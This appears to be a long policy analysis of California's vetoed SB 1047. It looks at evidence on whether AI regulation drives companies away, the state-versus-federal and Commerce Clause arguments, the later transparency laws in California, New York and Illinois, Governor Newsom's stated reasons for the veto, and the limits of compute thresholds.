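In September 2024 Meta kept its word and released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images, although they could use the smaller text-only ones. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar restriction. But Meta did launch its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch and at first with fewer features.

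Apple relented sooner, bringing its main set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, to European iPhones at the end of March 2025, five months after American users got them. It continued to withhold iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a Mac.

These cases show that legal uncertainty can keep a product from customers for months or years. They are weaker evidence about a duty of care, because Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training and Apple's was over a competition law that might have forced it to open its features to rivals. Both companies could also limit the damage to their sales, because Meta's licence let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the withheld models, and Apple could keep selling the phones.

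A closer test came in August 2025, when the EU's AI Act began to require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to offer their new models in Europe. But the European Commission could not fine them under these rules for the first year, so their early behaviour may reveal little about how they would respond to a serious penalty.

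### Companies that did leave California

Uber's self-driving cars are the clearest example of a rule pushing a technology project out of California. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in them in San Francisco without a state test permit, which cost $150 and required the company to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over. Twenty other companies already had the permit. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a human sat behind the wheel. After a week the state revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, and Uber put them on a truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

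Uber returned to California within three months, obtaining a state permit in March 2017, and tested in both states. In March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Ducey suspended the tests there and Uber soon closed its Arizona programme. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight had both contributed to the crash.

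Uber's departure is evidence that regulation can drive a firm away, since Uber left because of a rule and another state competed for its business. But leaving was unusually easy. Uber could move 16 cars in a day, and the permit applied only to driving on Californian roads, so leaving ended the obligation at once. A frontier lab with Californian customers could not have moved so quickly, and moving would not have immediately ended its obligations under SB 1047.

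Andreessen Horowitz named three other companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere. It called one of them HP, but the article it cited is about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which separated from HP in 2015.

| Company | What it announced | Main reasons | What it kept in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Moving its headquarters to Houston, December 2020 | Lower costs and recruitment | A large campus in San Jose |
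| Apple | A $1 billion campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina, April 2021 | Expansion, with the help of state tax breaks | Its headquarters in Cupertino |
| Tesla | Moving its headquarters to Austin, October 2021 | Housing costs, long commutes and lack of space | Its Fremont factory |

Regulation played some part. In 2020 Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla after county officials kept its Fremont factory closed during the pandemic. But none of the three companies said it was moving because of product safety rules. Tesla also opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023, less than two years after it announced the move to Austin. A company can therefore move its headquarters out of California while much of its skilled work stays or returns.

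Housing and taxes, rather than technology law, could explain many departures. In late 2025, for example, companies linked to Google co-founder Larry Page left California ahead of a proposed one-off tax on billionaires, so their moves are not good evidence about the effects of AI regulation.

California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, after an assessment for the state's Attorney General had put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion. No exodus of firms followed. American venture investment reached a record in 2021, according to Axios (2026), and California still received more of it than any other state. Low interest rates and the pandemic's demand for online services probably explain most of that boom. The law was also milder than GDPR, since it exempted many small companies and, as Jia and colleagues noted, allows firms to collect data unless the customer opts out.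 California regulated its largest industry without an obvious loss, but it is unknown how much faster the industry might have grown without the law.

### California's AI industry since the veto

The Bay Area was already far ahead when the Legislature was debating SB 1047. In 2023 its companies raised more than $27 billion, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups, as Bloomberg Law reported. Its lead has since grown:

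| Period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bay Area's share of global AI startup funding | More than half |
| 2024 | The same | More than half |
| 2025 | The same | About 60% |
| 2025 | California's share of US AI startup funding | 80% |
| January to August 2026 | California's share of all US venture funding | At least 75% |

The 2024 figure comes from the governor's office. TechBriefly (2026) gives the Bay Area's total for 2025 as $126 billion out of $211 billion. The 80% is from a Crunchbase analysis that CryptoRank republished. According to that analysis, it is California's highest share since Crunchbase began tracking AI funding. These databases revise their categories, so small changes from year to year mean little. For instance, TechBriefly's total for 2023 is $65 billion, and $27 billion is only 42% of that.

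The last row covers the first months of SB 53, the transparency law California passed in September 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026) reported that Californian companies had raised about $366 billion by 20 August. This was almost twice the state's previous record, set in 2025, and more than three times the total for the other 49 states. Government Technology (2026) put California's share at around 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. It is close to California's total up to August divided by the $412.7 billion Axios reported for the whole country up to June.

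OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together 59% of California's $366 billion total, although PYMNTS describes their share as half. Without them, California would still have raised about $149 billion, more than the other 49 states combined, which raised less than $122 billion.

Four of the five leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, still have their headquarters in the Bay Area. SpaceX, a Texas company, took over the fifth, xAI, in 2026. Musk had announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would move from California, and blamed a state law governing what schools tell parents about children's gender identity. He endorsed SB 1047 the following month, so fear of AI regulation probably doesn't explain the move.

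AI jobs are spread more widely across the country than AI funding. California had 15.7% of American job postings for AI skills in 2024, according to Stanford's *AI Index*, ahead of Texas with 8.8% and New York with 5.8%. California's share of funding is far higher, partly because banks, hospitals and defence companies all over the country hire people who can use AI. Developers also spend much of the money they raise in California on data centres elsewhere. OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its largest data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Cheap land and quick access to electricity are reason enough to build there. The technology industry was also laying people off during these years, so total technology employment in the Bay Area is a poor measure of the effect of AI laws.

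### What the boom can and can't show

These figures do not fit well with the predictions made in 2024. But the boom might have hidden a substantial loss. If SB 53 had cost California 5% of its venture investment in 2026, its companies would have raised $385 billion without the law. Nobody could detect that difference in a year when the total nearly doubled.

The growth of AI would have raised California's share of American venture investment even if the state had become no more attractive. NVCA (2026) reports that AI companies took 50.9% of American venture money in 2024 and 65.4% in 2025. Suppose California received 80% of the money for AI and 40% of the rest in both years. Its overall share would have risen from 60% to 66%. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* attributes the state's gains to the developers, founders, investors and skilled workers already there.

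A few very large deals also make up most of the totals. Axios found that deals of at least $100 million accounted for over 81% of American venture investment in the first half of 2026. These deals mostly go to established companies that chose their location years ago, so they are poor evidence of where a new founder would go.

Companies' response to SB 53 is evidence against the broad prediction that they would leave a state that singled out frontier developers for regulation. But SB 53 contains no duty of care, so their response doesn't show what they would have done under a law that let the state sue them over unreasonable risks. The period between the veto and the end of 2025 is even weaker evidence, because neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 was in force.

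Some of the original predictions also depended on provisions that the Legislature changed before the vote. Chamber of Progress called the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California", and Andreessen Horowitz thought developers would probably work elsewhere rather than build in a "kill switch". Those two predictions would have remained untested even if SB 1047 had become law.

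### Where new companies start

If regulation does drive companies away, the earliest signs should appear in where founders start new ones. Andreessen Horowitz cited an industry report that ranked California ninth for the number of new technology businesses established in 2023. That is surprisingly low for the state with the most people and the largest technology industry, and it is some evidence that California was already struggling to attract founders. However, the figure covers all technology businesses and predates any Californian law on frontier models.

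Carta's data are more recent and cover very young companies. The firm's software keeps track of who owns shares in startups, and its figures allow a comparison of the spring of 2025, before SB 53 passed, with the spring of 2026, after it took effect:

| Place | Share of US pre-seed funding, Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 42.9% | 52% |
| New York | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Five northeastern states, including New York | 27.4% | 18% |
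| Six southern states, including Texas | About 16% | 18% |

California gained far more than any other state. Austin grew faster, from $43.3 million to $227 million, and Texas overtook New York. Some of Austin's new founders may have been avoiding California, but Austin gained only $184 million, compared with about $490 million for the Bay Area. A few large funding rounds can also change a city's total for a single quarter.

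The growth was concentrated in the Bay Area, where pre-seed funding rose by 64% to $1.26 billion. The state's total rose only from about $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, so funding in the rest of California must have fallen from roughly $430 million to $240 million, even though San Diego's total rose fivefold. SB 53 applies equally in Los Angeles and San Francisco, so it can't explain this difference, which is probably due to the pull of the AI industry.

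Carta's comparison measures dollars, so if California's rounds grew larger, the state could gain dollars while losing founders. Nationally, companies on Carta did raise more money per deal from fewer deals. Deal counts are a better guide, and another Crunchbase analysis on CryptoRank found that the Bay Area's share of both seed deals and seed dollars rose in 2025. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) reported that the Bay Area raised more that year than the next seven American startup centres combined, based on Carta data that omit many of the largest AI deals.

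Most of these startups will never train a frontier model, so neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 would apply to them. The founders most relevant to this question are the few who leave a leading lab to start another. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in early 2025. Yann LeCun, who had opposed SB 1047, left Meta and based his new company in Paris, under the EU's stricter rules. He said Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with language models for the research he wanted to do.

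To test the claim properly, a researcher would need a state that had adopted a duty of care. The researcher could then use the design that Jin and colleagues used for GDPR, comparing frontier developers with smaller AI companies, inside and outside the state, before and after the law. If the law drove developers away, the state's share of new frontier labs would fall without a similar fall for AI companies too small for the law to cover. But there are only about five leading developers, so one founder's personal preference for another location could change the result. Tracking each company's decisions would be more informative, such as where it opens its next research office, how many people it transfers, and whether it releases models later in the regulated state than elsewhere.

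## Should states regulate frontier AI, or only Congress?

If a California law still applies to a company that moves to Texas, California is in effect making rules for companies in Texas. Several of SB 1047's opponents thought Congress should make such rules instead. OpenAI said so in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, and objected in particular to state agencies overseeing weapons risks. Representative Lofgren had questioned the role of state legislation two weeks earlier. Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that the bill was unconstitutional.

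These objections to state regulation need different answers. Fifty conflicting sets of rules would be a practical problem even if each set were constitutional. The claim that national security is a federal matter concerns which government has the knowledge and authority to handle it. A court could strike down a state law only for violating the Constitution or conflicting with federal law, not for being inconvenient or badly informed.

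### Fifty sets of rules

A frontier developer can't train a separate version of its model for each state, so it has to satisfy every state's law at once. Adam Thierer told Congress in 2025 that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

Thierer also said that Sacramento and Albany should not be "dictating AI policy for the entire nation". This complaint is in tension with the first one. If companies everywhere follow the strictest state's law, they have only one set of rules to learn, but most Americans did not elect the legislature that wrote them.

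Wiener's main reply was that nobody else would act. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the objecting members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law.

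Under Section 22609, SB 1047 would have yielded to federal law. The clause would have changed little, because the Constitution already makes federal law supreme, but it is evidence against the idea that California was trying to shut Congress out.

Wiener was right about Congress, which had still not passed a frontier AI law by November 2026. His privacy example shows that a state can safely go first, since companies managed to comply with California's law and it did not break the national market. But other states may not copy the first one. About twenty have since passed privacy laws of their own, most of them closer to Virginia's than to California's, and a national company has to keep track of the differences. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) drew the opposite lesson from Wiener's, arguing from earlier digital laws that a patchwork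 is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

### National security

A federal agency can test a model against classified information about biological weapons and ask the intelligence services who is trying to steal the model's weights, but California's Attorney General can't. If the state had sued a developer under SB 1047 for careless testing, the best evidence of the danger might have been classified and unavailable to both the state and the court.

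Federal actions in 2026 support this argument. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the federal government, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 June the federal government used its export control powers, which states do not have, to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen.

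The federal government is responsible for national security, but states can normally still require dangerous businesses to be careful. California, for example, requires chemical plants to plan for accidental releases, even though terrorists might also attack the plants. SB 1047 would have left developers to test their models for weapons risks and asked the state to judge whether they had done it properly.

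The federal testing agreements are also voluntary. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, the White House briefly explored government review of models before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme. A developer could refuse to take part without breaking any federal rule. So there is a strong case for having federal experts do the most sensitive testing, but a much weaker one for leaving developers without any state duty until Congress creates a federal duty.

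California's later law, SB 53, shows how a state can accommodate federal work. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact published documents to protect national security and lets state officials share incident reports with the federal government.

### Would SB 1047 have violated the Commerce Clause?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. SB 1047 treated California and out-of-state developers alike, so Andreessen Horowitz relied on a more lenient test for laws that don't discriminate.

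That test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its existing plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant, mainly so that the boxes would name Arizona as the source. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower. It said a law that treats everyone equally and serves a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

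Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. It correctly added that a majority of the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the *Pike* test, which weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), though California won that case.

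The dispute was over a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all of the farms were in other states, and the producers said that compliance would raise their costs by about 9%. They argued first that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. No justice accepted a general rule of that kind. They also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, and on this the justices split:

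| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers describe a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

The producers needed five justices to answer yes to both questions, and only four did. Six justices preserved the balancing test, but a challenger still has to win on both questions.

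The first hurdle might have been lower for SB 1047. Barrett thought judges cannot weigh a farmer's costs against a voter's moral objection to cruelty. Property damage from a cyberattack is easier to compare with the cost of preventing it, so she might have been willing to weigh the two.

Andreessen Horowitz would then have had to show that the burden clearly outweighed the local benefit. Its best argument is that only about 12% of Americans live in California, so most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people elsewhere. If five developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, the total would be $25 million a year. If damage fell in proportion to population, preventing a $500 million attack would save Californians $60 million. The bill would have had to prevent one such attack about every two and a half years for the savings to Californians to match the compliance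 costs. For a $50 billion attack, once in 240 years would be enough. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty favours the state because courts applying this test strike down a law only if its burden is clearly excessive.

The criminal laws don't eliminate the benefit either, because they punish attackers, while SB 1047 was meant to make an attack less likely. Much of the burden would also have fallen on companies based in California, which had ample opportunity to lobby the Legislature. The pork producers had much less influence there.

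The bill gave the firm a stronger argument by not requiring any connection to California. *Ross* did not allow states to regulate people with no connection to them. The pork law avoids this problem because it applies to sales in California, even though a farmer in Iowa may have to build bigger pens to make those sales. But a court would probably have read a similar limit into SB 1047 instead of striking it down.

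So the firm was probably wrong that SB 1047 as a whole would fail, though its prediction of lengthy litigation was plausible. The enacted text of SB 53 also lacks an explicit link to the state, although KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists one in all three frontier AI laws passed since the veto.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two Andreessen Horowitz staff members, later added in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that inaction by Congress does not give states the authority to fill the gap. This is true but does not help their case much, because states already have a general power to protect their residents' safety and don't need Congress to grant it. A state law still must not burden interstate commerce excessively, but whether it does so doesn't depend on Congress's inaction.

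### Did the patchwork appear?

Three states had passed frontier AI laws by late 2026. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. These transparency laws require publication and reporting but set no duty to keep risk reasonable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

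In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that differed from California's bill in its definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025) reported that she offered to replace it with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stricter terms. She signed the resulting amendment in March 2026.

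The copying extended to the statements of purpose. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain the same sentence, which says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The sentence does not create an obligation in either law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
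| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same, but academic research at accredited colleges is exempt | Same as California |
| Documents to publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit findings |
| Documents to send to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
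| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The summaries of these laws disagree in places. KPMG lists the disclosure statement as unique to Illinois, but the New York act has a section titled "Large frontier developer disclosure". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for both the Illinois safety framework duty and the audits, while KPMG mentions 2028 only for the audits.

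All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

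Alder, which used 2 × 10^26 operations, would be a frontier developer in all three states. If its revenue were $200 million, it would avoid most of the duties. In California it would still have to publish a short report on each new model, report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the state could not use them against Alder even if Alder concealed an incident.

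If Alder's revenue then rose to $600 million, one compliance programme could satisfy all three states. Alder would write one framework, publish one report per model, run one whistleblower channel, hire an auditor every year and report every incident within 72 hours, or 24 if lives were at risk. The laws differ mainly in how much they require, and none appears to forbid what another requires. Alder would still have to send its reports to three sets of officials and pay Illinois a share of the cost of administering its law. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states had created a "de facto national compliance standard", though developers would need to plan for the differences.

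The predicted patchwork of conflicting state laws has therefore not emerged so far for frontier models. OpenAI also changed its position and in 2026 endorsed the three states' common approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Thierer's other complaint has held up better. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population, but a developer that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to let an auditor check its compliance with that framework to satisfy Illinois law. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. People in other states will benefit from the audits and bear some of the cost without having voted for them.

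The state laws may also diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers. An office in New York will review that state's definitions. Officials in different states can also interpret the same wording differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how detailed a safety framework must be among the choices California still has to make. If all fifty states copied the template but each named its own agency, a developer might have to send fifty reports in the first 72 hours of an emergency.

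A duty of care would have been harder to keep uniform across states. Two legislatures can easily adopt the same 72-hour deadline, but courts in California and Illinois could disagree about what a reasonable developer would do. Developers already face that problem in ordinary negligence suits, though a state duty would have added to it. The agreement among three transparency laws is only modest evidence that states would have interpreted SB 1047's standard consistently.

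Most of the state AI bills that critics count concern subjects other than frontier AI. Dunne counts over 1,200 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. MultiState, which tracks such bills, finds that only a handful each session deal with catastrophic harm. Many of the rest cover subjects such as employers' use of AI and children's use of chatbots. State laws on these other subjects may well be forming a patchwork, although the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus. Even if there is a patchwork, a ban on frontier AI laws would not fix it.

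### Attempts to block the state laws

The first serious attempt to preempt state laws came in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would probably have prevented California from enforcing SB 53 until the mid-2030s. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to discourage states from regulating AI through executive action. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

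An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress has given it, can override one. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular law was invalid, and if it relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, it would face the same difficulties with *Ross* as Andreessen Horowitz does. The threat to funding did not depend on winning a case. Dunne credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow AI legislation.

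The order did not have that effect on frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, and New York completed its amendment the same month. Levy reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (quoted in Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In August KPMG still thought it unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three laws.

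Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a draft bill in June that would give large developers federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Dunne describes the draft as a federal version of the approach taken by California, New York and Illinois, whose own laws it would override.

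## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and do his reasons hold?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but did not accept the claim that only Congress should regulate frontier AI. He wrote in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He also wrote that "[s]afety protocols must be adopted", although SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to adopt them.

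He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate, and gave four reasons:

1. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security".
2. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.
3. It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
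4. It lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom did not define this phrase, but he seems to have meant evidence about how AI's abilities and risks are developing.

Only some of this came from the industry's case against the bill:

| Industry objection | Newsom's position in the message |
|---|---|
| The law should regulate uses of AI, not models | Agreed |
| Compute and cost are poor measures of danger | Agreed, but because small models would escape |
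| The risks are speculative | Wanted more evidence, but called the threats real |
| The bill would slow innovation | Agreed, in half a sentence |
| Frontier AI is a matter for the federal government | Disagreed |
| "Reasonable care" is too vague | No mention |
| Developers should not answer for strangers' misuse | No mention |
| Companies would stop releasing open weights | No mention |
| Developers would leave California | No mention |

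Newsom therefore vetoed the bill without criticising its duty of care. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* argues that the bill's liability provisions broke with established norms and that Newsom "ultimately agreed", but the passage it quotes as proof is about deployment, not liability. Andrew Ng's *A victory for innovation and open source* has better grounds for welcoming the governor's call for evidence, but it goes further than Newsom did by dismissing the risks behind the bill as having "little basis in science".

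### What he had said beforehand

Newsom had talked about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was trying to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones, and thought some other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical".

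Newsom also said he found the decision hard. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) recounts how he had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage about whether he should sign. He called SB 1047 the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was".

In these reported remarks, Newsom worried that the bill would do too much. Twelve days later he wrote that it covered too few models, and the California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution".

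### Were these his real reasons?

Many supporters of the bill thought Newsom's reasons did not hold. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that, according to the governor, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, doubted that anyone in California believed Newsom's explanation, and predicted that if a more comprehensive bill reached him "he'd veto that one too". Thezvi agreed, and suggested instead that Newsom feared for the industry, had been persuaded by its lobbyists, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions.

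Nancy Pelosi, an ally of the governor, didn't seem to share his reasoning. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate AI, but the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that Newsom's veto letter had criticised the bill for leaving small models alone.

The two complaints are not strictly contradictory, because a law can be too strict about harmless uses of large models and too lax about dangerous uses of small ones. Someone who believed both could fairly call it badly aimed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* pointed to the rest of the message and argued that "it's too weak" was not his actual reason. But to fix the bill as Newsom described, the Legislature would have had to regulate small developers and the businesses that use their models. That would probably have increased the chilling effect he had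 warned about, so Piper's prediction is plausible.

Wiener also said that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was moving through the Legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Governors often keep quiet about pending bills, so this is little evidence of Newsom's motives. But it weakens his case for a veto, because the Legislature amended the bill ten times and could have extended it to small, specialised models if he had asked.

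Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom clearly intended to regulate AI further, and if necessary to make California the country's main AI regulator. Ball called the veto wise, but for a different reason than Newsom's. The bill combined liability, audits, customer checks at data centres, whistleblower protection and a public computing project, which Ball thought was too much for one law. Ball suggested taking the pieces separately, starting with audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

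Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025 helps to test both readings. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the law as aimed at large developers. Ball had been right that Newsom meant to regulate, and the new law resembled Ball's smaller pieces. But SB 53 has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. If Newsom thought a law limited to large models was worse than no law, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have changed his mind, or decided that some false security was acceptable in a law that cost developers less. Either way, a bill's focus on large models was probably not enough by itself to make him reject it.

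The evidence about political influence is weaker. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, but the Los Angeles Times reported that this covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. This shows that he had supporters in the industry, but not that their donations changed his decision. In the month of the veto, he also signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed.

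Public opinion probably did not push Newsom towards a veto. In a poll that Ball helped to word, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it, though few voters had thought much about the subject. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials may have thought a veto was safer because they lacked the expertise to predict the bill's effects and had heard so many warnings from industry.

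Thezvi used share prices to test whether the chilling effect was real. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the bill's odds of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket, but technology shares barely reacted. If investors had expected the law to cut the chipmaker Nvidia's value by 5%, that 26-point fall should have raised its share price by about 1.3%. Nvidia's shares often moved more than that on an ordinary day in 2024. The test can therefore rule out a disaster for the industry but not a moderate cost, and it doesn't cover startups whose shares weren't publicly traded.

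### Compute as a filter

Whatever Newsom's motives were, his argument about thresholds may be right. He presented a choice between regulating by cost and computation and evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 did some of both, using compute and cost to decide which developers had to test their models, and then basing their duties on the risks. If a developer's tests showed that its model could not help anyone cause a critical harm, the developer could release it.

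The threshold would have required unnecessary testing of harmless models above it, though this testing would have cost little compared with training. It would also have exempted dangerous models below it from every duty except the whistleblower protection, which was the mistake Newsom warned about.

### Small, specialised models

The best example for Newsom's second reason comes from biology. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of SB 1047's threshold. In September 2025 researchers reported that they had used Evo models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its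 training data. A less careful developer could include them, and SB 1047 would not have applied to a model of this size.

A specialized model is most useful to someone who already has a laboratory and the training to use it, whereas a general model can also guide a beginner. The two kinds create different dangers, so a legislature could give them different thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did this, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Although Newsom's example is a good reason to add a second threshold to the bill, it is a poor reason to leave the largest models without any duty.

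### DeepSeek, reasoning and distillation

Four months after the veto, DeepSeek seemed to prove that size no longer mattered. It had reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, about an eighteenth of SB 1047's $100 million threshold. That figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. But it is the right figure to compare with the threshold, which would have left them out too.

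In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, so part of its ability comes from the computing it uses each time it runs. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, seventeen days before the veto. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek later said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

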